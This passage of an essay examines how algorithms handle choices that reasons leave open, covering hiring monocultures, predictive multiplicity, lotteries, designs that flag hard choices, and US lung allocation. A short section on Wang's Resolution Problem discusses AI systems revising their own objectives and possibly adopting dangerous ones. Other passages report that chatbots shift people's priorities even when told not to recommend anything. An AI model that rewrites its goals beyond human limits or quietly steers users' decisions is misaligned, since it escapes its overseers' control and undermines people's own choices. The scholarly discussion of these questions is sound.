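The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changing that article in a separate bill in November 2025. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the bill would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Later, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise between the member states had dropped the change. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two bills as having "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI bill. On that evidence, Article 22 is unchanged, although the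 separate bill could still change it.

For now, this leaves a gap for applicants like Ana. If the employer follows the program, the GDPR probably entitles Ana to an account of how it ranked her. If the employer considers the ranking but decides for herself, the decision is not solely automated, and Ana probably cannot yet rely on Article 86 either. She can still ask for her personal data, which should include the scores the program gave her, but the employer may not have to tell her what settled the choice.

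## One weighting applied to many people

Suppose Ana applies to ten employers, each of which interviews anyone who scores at least 6.65. Each employer sets its own weight, w, on experience and is equally likely to choose any value from 0.4 to 0.7. Ana's total is 5 + 3w, so she gets an interview wherever the weight is at least 0.55, which is half the range. Her chance of getting no interviews is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

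Now suppose all ten employers buy the same program, which gives experience a weight of 0.5. Ana scores 6.5 everywhere and gets no interviews. If the designers had chosen 0.6, she would have scored 6.8 and got all ten, while Ben would have scored 6.6 and got none.

If the designers were equally likely to choose any weight in the range, Ana would average five interviews in both situations. But with separate weights she would nearly always get between two and eight, while with a shared weight she would get either ten or none.

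### How often programs reject the same people

The contrast is less stark in practice, because human recruiters often share the same prejudices and a vendor's programs may differ from client to client. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured how often one vendor's programs rejected the same people. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and then told employers whom to consider. Its records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like a group of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role. The models mostly differed, but they drew on the same stored game results, and an applicant could not replay the games for 330 days.

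Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. Both figures are higher than independent decisions would produce, but the second represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

To see whether applying more widely would have helped, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, they also limited each person to positions linked by shared applicants to the ones that person had applied for. Under that limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

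For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The fictitious applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had tried to make the fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas some real applicants are poorly suited to most of the jobs they try for, and even independent employers would keep rejecting them. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere were like Ana, whom another reasonable weighting would have favoured.

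### Whether systematic exclusion is wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they exclude the same people on a large scale. They begin with a single employer. Calling her decision arbitrary, they think, most plausibly means that her method serves her own aims badly. An employer who interviewed only people with purple shoelaces would be foolish, but Creel and Hellman deny that she would wrong the people she turned away, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong them if she discriminated by race or broke a promise about her criteria, but the wrong would then be the discrimination or the broken promise, not the arbitrariness.

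When many employers or lenders use the same method, however, someone it rejects can lose a large share of her opportunities, and Creel and Hellman think that such a loss needs a justification. An arbitrary method cannot provide one, and although a sensible method provides some justification because it serves the employers' aims, this may not be enough. On their view, the basic problem is the systematic exclusion, and arbitrariness matters because it leaves the exclusion without a justification.

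Ana's case falls between these two. The reasons permit a weight of 0.5, so it is not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, and a single employer can defend it on that ground. But this is a weak defence of excluding Ana from ten jobs, because the employers could have used different permissible weights and still interviewed only suitable people.

One could object that consistency is a form of fairness. A shared program gives two applicants with identical scores the same result wherever they apply, whereas ten human recruiters might accept one and reject the other. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) add in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a single shared ranking may make discrimination easier to detect and correct.

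Consistency is a strong reason for an employer to use the same weight for everyone who applies for a job. If she used 0.5 for Ana and 0.6 for someone with the same scores, Ana would have a fair complaint. But consistency does not require ten employers to use the same weight. As Creel and Hellman point out, people are alike or unalike only with respect to some purpose, and a firm that needs someone to run a team tomorrow can reasonably care more about experience than a firm that is hiring trainees. The argument for consistency is stronger for a public agency with ten offices, because they all decide on behalf of the same body.

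### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan object on different grounds, arguing that a shared ranking does not leave more people without jobs. Ben can accept only one of the ten jobs, so once he takes the first, Ana moves up the list for the second. If three people compete for two jobs, one will go without however the employers rank them. If every ranking is equally likely, each person has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the employers share a ranking.

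The calculation about Ana's ten applications therefore depends on a fixed pass mark with no limit on how many people can pass. This might be true of lenders who lend to anyone with a high enough score. It can also be true of interviews, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who would not get the job anyway.

They are right about how many people go without jobs, but a shared weight can affect who those people are. Suppose 100 people have Ana's scores, 100 have Ben's, and 100 employers each have one job to fill. With a shared weight of 0.5, every job goes to someone with Ben's scores. If the employers' weights are spread evenly over the admissible range, about 57 jobs go to people with Ben's scores and 43 to people with Ana's. Either way, 100 people go without jobs, but the shared weight excludes everyone whose main strength is experience.

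This would be especially worrying if the excluded people mostly belonged to one social group, such as older workers. Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared ranking does not always make this more likely. If every available program puts some group at the bottom, sharing one program guarantees that a group is excluded, while using separate programs may avoid this. But if none of the programs is that biased, only separate programs can exclude a whole group.

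Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the argument that several programs together can select better candidates than one, because the programs make different mistakes. This argument assumes there is a correct ranking for the programs to approximate, so it does not apply to Ana and Ben if neither is better. It can apply to programs that predict facts.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when a program only has to predict a fact, the available data may not determine which model to use. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) named this problem predictive multiplicity and proposed ways to measure it.

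A version of their first example shows how this can happen. An employer has records of 100 former employees, 25 for each combination of two features, such as having a degree and having previous experience. People with exactly one of the two did well, and people with both or neither did badly. No rule that adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off can classify everyone correctly. The best such rules get 75 people right, and there are four ways to do this, each misclassifying a different group of 25. Any two of these four rules disagree about 50 people, and each of the 100 people would pass under at least one rule and fail under another.

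Marx and colleagues then examined eight sets of criminal justice records from the United States. One set came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and they used it to predict whether 5,380 people would be rearrested. The best weighted rule was wrong about a third of the time. They compared this rule with every similar rule whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Switching to one of these rules would have reversed 17 per cent of the predictions, and 44 per cent of the people would have received a different prediction from at least one of them. Across the eight sets, the share of people whose prediction would have changed under at least one such rule ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

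The uncertainty affected some groups more than others. In a set of records about violent crime, the prediction depended on the choice of rule for 72.9 per cent of African Americans but only 37.2 per cent of white people.

These predictions were not very accurate, which partly explains the size of the effect. When two rules disagree about whether someone will be rearrested, one of them must be wrong, so rules that make few mistakes cannot disagree often. But counting reversed predictions misses some disagreements. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show that models can agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still disagree about how risky a person is, which matters if an organisation ranks people by risk.

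Later research suggests that organisations cannot rely on this variety to protect people from repeated rejection. Bommasani and colleagues cite 2025 work on how models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or other components. They also found that pymetrics's models often agreed, even though the company had trained them for different jobs. An applicant whom one model rejects might do well under another equally accurate model, but perhaps no employer uses that model.

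Predictive multiplicity is underdetermination by data, not by reasons. Each person in the COMPAS records either was or was not rearrested, and better data might show which rule predicts this best. But more data about Ana and Ben would not show whether to use a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, even if, as Forrester holds, one weight is correct.

The two problems can still look the same to the person who loses. In both, several standards are equally defensible but give her different results, and whoever chooses one decides her case without a reason to prefer that standard. Marx and colleagues recommend that developers report how many predictions depend on the choice of model, just as they report error rates. They also suggest that organisations consider giving people the favourable prediction when good models disagree. A court could do this for many defendants, because releasing one does not prevent it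 from releasing another, but an employer with one job to fill cannot hire both Ana and Ben.

### Lotteries for scarce places

When there are too few places for everyone with a good claim, one alternative is to draw lots. Some schools and medical schools have admitted students this way, and some healthcare providers used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that organisations should use lotteries more often when they rely on predictions about people.

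Their argument draws on Broome's theory of fairness, which is separate from his view about vagueness. Broome thinks some people have a claim to a good, which means fairness requires giving it to them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the one who does not get it still had a claim, and giving him an equal chance is the next best way to respect it. Broome extends this to unequal claims, so a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should have a slightly smaller chance rather than no chance.

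Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries can produce very unfair results. Suppose one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with a treatment and another has a 1 per cent chance. If each patient's chance in the lottery matches the strength of his claim, the second patient will occasionally win. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest drawing lots only among people near the cut-off. For example, if 200 people apply for 50 places, the top 25 could get places automatically, and the next 50 could enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 25.

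In one set of simulations, this kind of partial lottery made the selected group about 2 per cent less suitable on average. With three or more organisations, it also cut by over 20 per cent the share of people whom every organisation rejected. But in these simulations one person could win places from several organisations, which is realistic for interviews but not for full-time jobs. If each person could hold only one place, the lottery would change who was left out but not how many.

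Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records of unemployed people to test how much a lottery reduces accuracy. The aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the models selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, they were right about 63.3 per cent of them. Allocating half of the places by lottery near the cut-off reduced this by only 0.8 percentage points.

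Another version of the lottery directly uses predictive multiplicity. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different random samples of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 models got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many models had selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 per cent of the places and reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues think the frequent disagreement among human recruiters is a poor substitute for a lottery as a source of variation, because human bias often concentrates bad results on marginalised groups. A properly run lottery would not depend on how anyone feels about the applicants.

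In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel defends randomisation by arguing that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system. This argument holds only if a cheap and feasible alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Randomisation may meet this condition if more applicants would then be considered by at least one recruiter. The condition is harder to meet when the number of jobs is fixed, because giving a job to one person by lottery means that someone else does not get it.

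### Objections to lotteries

If Ben wins a random draw, the employer can tell Ana only that both were eligible and that he won, not why he deserved the job more. If he wins under a fixed weight instead, the employer can tell her what counted, but still not why he deserved the job more.

The employer could combine the two methods by drawing the weight at random and hiring whoever ranks higher at that weight. The employer could then tell Ana that the weight drawn was 0.48 and that Ben scored higher at that weight. Ana would know what counted in the decision and that how much it counted was decided at random. Drawing the weight at random resembles an earlier proposal, which Jain and colleagues build on, to choose at random among models that perform about equally well.

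A more serious worry is that lotteries waste small differences in merit. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that fairness may require giving jobs to the people with the strongest claims. They also argue that even if everyone should have some chance, more randomness is not always fairer. If two people ought to have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the first the job outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

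This objection is convincing when one candidate is better. A draw that included Cleo could give her the job even though Ana is better at every admissible weight. But if neither Ana nor Ben is better, a draw between them does not pass over a better candidate.

Lotteries near a predicted cut-off are harder to defend, because some of the people just above it have stronger claims. In the Swiss example, a loss of 0.8 percentage points means about eight places in every thousand would go to someone who would have found work within a year instead of someone who would not. Spreading opportunities more widely may justify that loss. A similar loss would be much harder to justify if the places were organ transplants and people died because of the mistakes.

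Finally, a lottery between Ana and Ben may seem unsuitable because they are not equally good, and Chang objects to tossing a coin in such cases. Her objection is more persuasive when people are choosing how to live. In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, she compares relying on AI to letting well-meaning parents choose your career, spouse and where you live. Each choice might be reasonable, but you would become the person your parents wanted. An employer who draws lots between two strangers does not give up control of her own life. Chang's comparison also seems to count more against a fixed weighting than against a lottery, because a fixed weighting pushes every open choice in the same direction.

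It is less clear what chances Ana and Ben should have. Jain and colleagues represent the strength of each claim with a number, which does not work if neither claim is stronger and the two are not equal. The employer could give Ben a 57 per cent chance, to match his share of the admissible range, but that share is a doubtful measure of his claim. Even odds are easier to defend. By giving even odds, the employer claims only that it has no good reason to give either candidate a better chance, not that they are equally good.

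Lotteries are suitable only when people compete for the same thing. Jain and colleagues reject them in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately. If good models give different predictions about whether someone will reoffend, the court should not draw lots to choose between them.

Employers who want to avoid excluding the same people everywhere also need to draw their weights separately. If a vendor drew one weight at random and built it into the program it sold to all ten employers, Ana would again get either ten interviews or none.

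## Designs that keep the open choice visible

An employer who wants to draw a weight at random first has to know that the choice between Ana and Ben is open, and a program that sorts candidates by a single score gives no sign of this. Philosophers and engineers have proposed designs that would reveal such choices, or would leave them to people. For Ana and Ben, the proposals divide the work as follows:

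| Design | What the program does | What people do | What the employer can tell Ana if Ben is hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | Applies a standard but never selects one | Choose the standard beforehand | Who chose the standard, and why |
| Compare weightings | Reports whether permissible weightings agree | Set the range of weightings | That another permissible weighting favoured her |
| Recognise and hand over | Stops when neither candidate is better | Decide the case | Who decided, and on what ground |
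| Support a commitment | Discusses the options | Adopt a reason as their own | Which reason the employer adopted |
| Resolve the choice | Revises its own priorities | Set limits on the revision | Which priority prevailed, if anyone can find out |
| Settle the trade-off in public | Applies published weights | Debate and adopt the weights | What the weights were and who adopted them |

An employer could combine several of these.

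### Leaving the standard to people

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot and should not resolve choices between options on a par. The first claim rests on training, which requires an objective function that gives every result a single score. If Chang is right about parity, no such function can represent the comparison between two options on a par, so optimising a function cannot settle the choice.

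Goodman's main example is a hiring program that is supposed to be fair to both sexes. He cites a survey of more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible conditions generally conflict. For example, suppose 60 per cent of the women who apply and 40 per cent of the men are suitable, and the program has no other information about them. If it scores every woman 0.6 and every man 0.4, the scores match the share of suitable people in each group, but a suitable man scores lower than a suitable woman. If it scores everyone 0.5, suitable men and women score the same, but the scores are too low for women as a group and too high for men. Goodman concludes that some ways of measuring fairness are on a par, and that people must commit to one before a developer can build it into a program.

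The proof shows only that a developer usually cannot satisfy every condition at once. One condition might still matter most in hiring. The claim that AI "cannot" resolve choices that reasons do not settle is also too strong if it means that no program can represent them. A program can do so with a set of objective functions, though not with a single one, as the range of weights for Ana and Ben shows.

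Goodman argues more convincingly that AI should not settle what fairness means. He calls delegating such choices unconscionable because they require people to commit to an understanding of what matters. That reason relies on Chang's view of commitment, but one can accept his conclusion without it. Applicants can question the people who chose a definition of fairness and campaign for a different one, which is harder if nobody chose the definition.

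Abstention also leaves room for automation, because Goodman allows a program to apply a definition to every applicant once people have committed to it. An employer who followed this advice would set the weight on experience herself, and could explain to Ana who chose 0.5 and why. But the ranking would not show her successor that another weight was permissible.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell advocates building machines that learn what people value by observing their choices. Goodman also concludes that if people create some of their reasons when they choose, their earlier behaviour cannot reveal those reasons to such a machine. Russell could reply that the machine might still learn that someone is undecided, and then ask her.

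### Comparing several weightings

Wang suggests how a program might detect that a choice is open. The program would use an ensemble, a group of scoring models that are identical except for slightly different weights on the objectives. Engineers usually combine the outputs of an ensemble by vote. Wang's program would instead report a preference only if every model scores the same option higher. It would report a tie if every model scores the two options equally, and otherwise flag the choice as hard. Wang bases the idea on Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings.

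Suppose the employer's program has four models, which give experience weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The first two rank Ben above Ana and the other two do the reverse, so the program flags the choice. If Ana's experience score rises from 8 to 8.5, the models still split two to two. A small improvement therefore does not remove the flag, whereas it would if the candidates were tied. The program does not flag the choice between Ana and Cleo, because all four models rank Ana higher.

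Now suppose the vendor uses only weights from 0.6 to 0.7. Ana scores higher than Ben at every weight in that range, so the program recommends her without flagging the choice, and the employer never learns that Ben was eligible too. The models' agreement may make the recommendation look more secure than a single score would. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which choices people see. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep the range narrow, since customers buy such programs to save time.

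The gaps between the weights matter too. If Dev had scored 6.75 on both criteria, he would have been the best candidate at weights between about 0.563 and 0.583. None of the four models uses a weight in that interval, so none would have ranked him first.

Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers many possible weights but assumes that one of them is correct and unknown. The ensemble assumes that no single set of weights is correct. Despite this difference in interpretation, both methods can detect that the order of Ana and Ben depends on the weight. The employer cannot tell from a flag whether Chang, Broome or Forrester is right about why the choice is open, but can still tell Ana that some permissible weights favoured her.

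A program would depend less on the vendor's range if it reported the weight at which the order changes. For instance, it could report that Ben is ahead if experience counts for less than 57 per cent, and Ana if it counts for more. The employer could then compare this figure with her own view of the job.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a program that produces a similar report when it matches patients to clinical trials. Language models translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas. A separate solver determines whether the patient is eligible, what the program has assumed where the record lacks information, and which minimal changes would reverse the result. The solver's answer is reliable only if the language models translate the documents correctly.

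However, VERDICT applies a fixed policy, and the changes it reports are changes to the patient's case, such as the stage of a cancer. Such a report would not show that the choice between Ana and Ben is open, and neither would a counterfactual explanation that leaves out the weight.

### Stopping for a human decision

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices. In a passage that Wang quotes, she adds that a machine facing one "should halt its processing and await human input". She does not want to restrict machines to giving advice. For years, algorithms have helped decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She doubts any government could stop machines from making more choices for people, so she would rather make those machines safer.

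People are already "in the loop" of many systems, for example when they have to launch an autonomous weapon or can abort its attack. Chang gives them the different task of settling what the reasons leave open. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang argued in a 2025 talk that a machine may be able to predict how someone would commit in a hard choice, but that its values and the person's will diverge if the person does not actually commit. If a program correctly predicts that the employer would commit to promise, and hires Ben, the employer still has not committed to anything. Even if Chang is wrong that commitments create reasons, this matters to Ana, because nobody has made the decision that she wants someone to explain.

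In the same talk, Chang criticised developers for using stand-ins for the qualities they care about, such as how closely an applicant's CV resembles those of current staff. Such stand-ins limit what a flag can achieve, because a program that scores resemblance could reject a better applicant for having an unusual CV, then flag a close choice between two applicants whose CVs look familiar.

Chang is now trying to build a system of the kind she recommends. *The Parity Model*, by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that she leads with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes. The UK's AI Security Institute includes the project in a list of research grants. The team works with simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, a program would score applicants on stated criteria and flag hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would then clarify which values matter most, and its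 answer would influence both the result and how the program ranks later applicants. The team is also developing a prototype app that identifies whether a personal choice is hard, discusses the values at stake and invites the user to commit. The Faculty's account gives no test results, so it does not show whether the program flags the right choices or how committees respond to the flags.

Letting the committee influence later rankings means that applicants with the same scores are treated consistently, but it has drawbacks. Suppose the committee says that promise matters more and hires Ben. If the program infers that the weight on experience must be below 0.571 and narrows its range, the next applicant with Ana's scores will lose to someone with Ben's without any flag. The committee in effect made this rule while looking at Ana's and Ben's files, so it cannot say, as the hospital could of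 its urgency rule, that it did not know whom the rule would help. The later applicant may also never learn that the choice was once open, unless the program records how and why its range narrowed.

### What stopping costs

Wang worries about self-driving cars that hand every hard choice to the driver, and thinks the same worry probably applies to algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems. Identifying hard choices makes more sense where a system does not have to choose very often or fast.

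Suppose a recruitment program makes 10,000 comparisons a month and flags 5 per cent of them for a manager to decide. If each takes her six minutes, the 500 flagged cases would take 50 hours a month. The number of flags depends on the range of weights. Of the six pairs formed by Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, four are flagged with a range from 0.4 to 0.7, but only one with a range from 0.6 to 0.7. An organisation that is short of time could therefore narrow the range to reduce the manager's workload, even if nobody has argued that the excluded weights were unreasonable.

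A better way to save time is to flag only disagreements that affect who gets the job. The narrower range flags only one pair, Ben and Cleo, and their order does not matter if there is one job and Ana is ahead of both.

Handing the choice to a manager also achieves little if the manager simply accepts the first name on the screen. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) cites preliminary studies from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can influence people as much as a human expert's. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, models shifted people's priorities even when told not to recommend anything. Both findings suggest that a program can influence a decision that a person formally makes.

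Neither finding shows how people respond when a program reports that neither option is better. Such a report might encourage a manager to think for herself or persuade her that the choice does not matter. If it adds that Ben leads over 57 per cent of the range, she may treat that figure as a reason to hire him, although it depends on where someone set the range's limits. Such details would be less likely to sway her if she wrote down what the job needs before seeing the program's rankings.

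Time pressure is a particular difficulty in war. The Faculty of Law reports that Goodman leads another project, still at an early stage, to develop personalised algorithms that would recognise the hard choices senior British and American commanders face in war games and operations. A commander under attack may not have time to consider a flag, even if one in a war game does.

When choices are too fast or too numerous for people to make, a program could make them without stopping and record which ones were open. For example, a self-driving car could follow its usual weights and log each time other permissible weights would have selected a different path. Its engineers could later check whether the usual weights had disadvantaged cyclists in thousands of these choices. Nobody would have decided each case, but someone could explain what settled them and change the weights. This logging would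 require extra computing, and Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Helping a person commit

When people do have time to decide, a program might help them. Villiger adopts Chang's account of parity and asks how a chatbot could assist someone who wants to commit. He imagines a person choosing between becoming a physician and a philosopher. While talking to a chatbot, she might realize that she wants to take responsibility for other people's well-being, in which case the chatbot has only prompted her to reflect. She might instead find a new consideration in its text, such as pursuing truth regardless of its practical use, and adopt that as her reason.

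Villiger thinks the choice remains hers if she recognises the consideration as a reason and endorses it, wherever she first came across it. He accepts the objection that the chatbot would become the author of her choice if she asked ChatGPT which career was better and simply committed to its answer.

This distinction is sensible but difficult to apply. Someone who has thought a paragraph over may explain their choice in the same way as someone who has merely absorbed it. Villiger also assumes, to keep the argument simple, that AI systems are free of the biases and inaccuracies they often have. With a real chatbot, it would help to ask for an equally good case for the other career before committing to either.

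Villiger wants AI systems to flag likely cases of parity, because people may otherwise miss the chance to commit. He briefly suggests three signs: the values differ in kind, neither dominates the other, and the data fit several equally good explanations. The first two signs can both be present without parity. Experience and promise differ in kind, and Ana and Cleo each lead on one, but Ana is better overall at every admissible weight. The third sign is hard to find in records of what people do because, as Villiger concedes, a commitment looks the same as a preference.

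This kind of help suits personal choices better than official ones. Suppose an employer talks to a chatbot, adopts a reason for choosing Ben, and hires him. She could tell Ana what that reason was, but she would still need the authority to act on it.

### Letting the program resolve the choice

A more ambitious design would let the program form a preference of its own. Wang distinguishes this from selecting an option, which a program can always do at random or by falling back on a single set of weights. To resolve a hard choice in Wang's sense, the program would have to go from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. People can often do this by reconsidering their aims. Wang's Resolution Problem is that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in a comparable way. Some systems can modify their own reward models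 to a limited extent, but only within frameworks that people designed for human purposes.

Wang is not sure that anyone should try to solve this problem. A system that can revise its objectives might adopt dangerous ones. Resolving hard choices would require only limited freedom, but that may be hard to distinguish from full autonomy. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves, even if machines become able to make them. The decisions of AI systems are already difficult to interpret, and letting the systems change their objectives could make this harder.

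However, Wang suggests that some hard choices may suit neither a human decision nor a random one. Wang also argues that randomisation breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. If an AI agent could be accountable for a hard choice, it would therefore have to resolve the choice instead of picking at random. Wang admits that this is "a big 'if'", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable.

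Wang lists three ways to deal with a choice that a program has identified as hard: refer it to a person, pick at random or let the program resolve it. Wang overlooks a fourth option, which is for people to adopt a rule in advance, as the hospital did when it decided to put urgency first. A program can apply such a rule as quickly as it can generate a random number, and the people who adopted the rule can explain it. This weakens the case for letting programs resolve hard choices themselves.

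The case is even weaker in hiring. If a program prioritized promise one week and switched to experience the next, Ana could lose the job because she applied a week too early.

### Settling the trade-off in public

Rules that people adopt in advance raise the question of who should adopt them. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as a political question. Chang developed her account for a single person or authority, but Dobbe and his colleagues apply it to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They want developers to look for hard choices throughout a system's development, and to let the people it affects help settle them.

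Dobbe and colleagues connect three theories of why choices are open with approaches to design: epistemicism with learning people's preferences from their behaviour, incomparability with refusing to build unsuitable systems, and vagueness of meaning with formal definitions of fairness. They argue that each approach is incomplete without the others. The connection between epistemicism and learning preferences is weaker than they suggest. On Forrester's view, people cannot know the correct ranking in hard cases, so observing more of their choices would not necessarily reveal it.

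Dobbe and colleagues identify four stages at which hard choices can arise. For a hiring program, the people involved would first agree on what the program is for and whom it should serve. They would then decide what it should measure, since nobody can weigh an applicant's promise if the program records only experience. Next, they would set its criteria and test how it performs in practice. Once employers were using it, applicants would need "exit", a real chance to avoid the program, and "voice", a way to press for changes.

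Dobbe and colleagues emphasise dissent because objections can reveal trade-offs that developers have not noticed. They want not building a system to remain an option if people still disagree about what it should measure. This may be reasonable for a hiring program, but it is less helpful for transplants, because doctors must decide who gets each organ even without a program.

The study of liver allocation by Bertsimas and colleagues shows how research can prepare policymakers for a public decision. As Wang describes it, the simulations showed which policies were not Pareto optimal, so policymakers could reject those without deciding how much regional equality was worth. They still had to choose among the remaining policies, but they could see the trade-offs each one involved.

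American lung allocation shows how a system works once the choice has been made. On 9 March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, introduced a single score. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Transplant Talk* (2023) had explained it to patients a week earlier. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists the points for each factor. Every patient gets a separate score for each organ offer, and the patient with the most points has the highest priority.

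The network set the original weights through several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers how much people value each factor from the choices they make. Valapour and colleagues report that this process gave 15 per cent of the score to candidate biology, such as antibodies that rule out many donors, and 20 per cent to patient access, which includes priority for children. The network can adjust these weights as the lung transplant community's views change.

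A patient can learn from the published points what counted and how much. But if participants had to choose between patients they could not rank, the analysis would still have turned their choices into exact weights. The points therefore do not show how easily another reasonable weighting would have changed the order.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early studies that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These results are a good reason to prefer the score to the system it replaced, but they do not show that its exact weights were the best ones.

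In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis found that more organs were being allocated out of sequence, meaning outside the ranking's order, and that the increase coincided with the new lung policy. HRSA revised the score to reduce travel distances, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but acknowledged that this would not completely solve the problem. Shorter journeys tend to favour patients at hospitals near the donor, so the revision also affects how the score weighs patients' claims against each other.

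The process was much less open than the one Dobbe and colleagues recommend. The Lung Transplant Foundation quotes a November 2025 summary in which the network's lung committee "voted unanimously not to change" the points. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the network to ask for clarification. The change went ahead, and a network bulletin of 7 May 2026 cited an emergency procedure. People were still submitting comments on the proposal in July.

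The Lung Transplant Foundation complains that the decision left patients out and that the network omitted clinical modelling. The foundation is an advocacy group campaigning against the change, but its point about modelling is reasonable. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* describes simulation as a standard tool for assessing trade-offs in allocating scarce resources, because it can compare policies without disrupting real transplants. Patients cannot easily judge a change in the weights if nobody has estimated how it will affect their chances.

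HRSA could reply that it had to act quickly because out-of-sequence allocation bypasses the score. This is also a serious problem for patients. When a lung goes to someone lower on the list, the published points cannot explain why a higher-ranked patient did not get it. Unless someone records who departed from the list and why, nobody will be able to tell that patient the reason.
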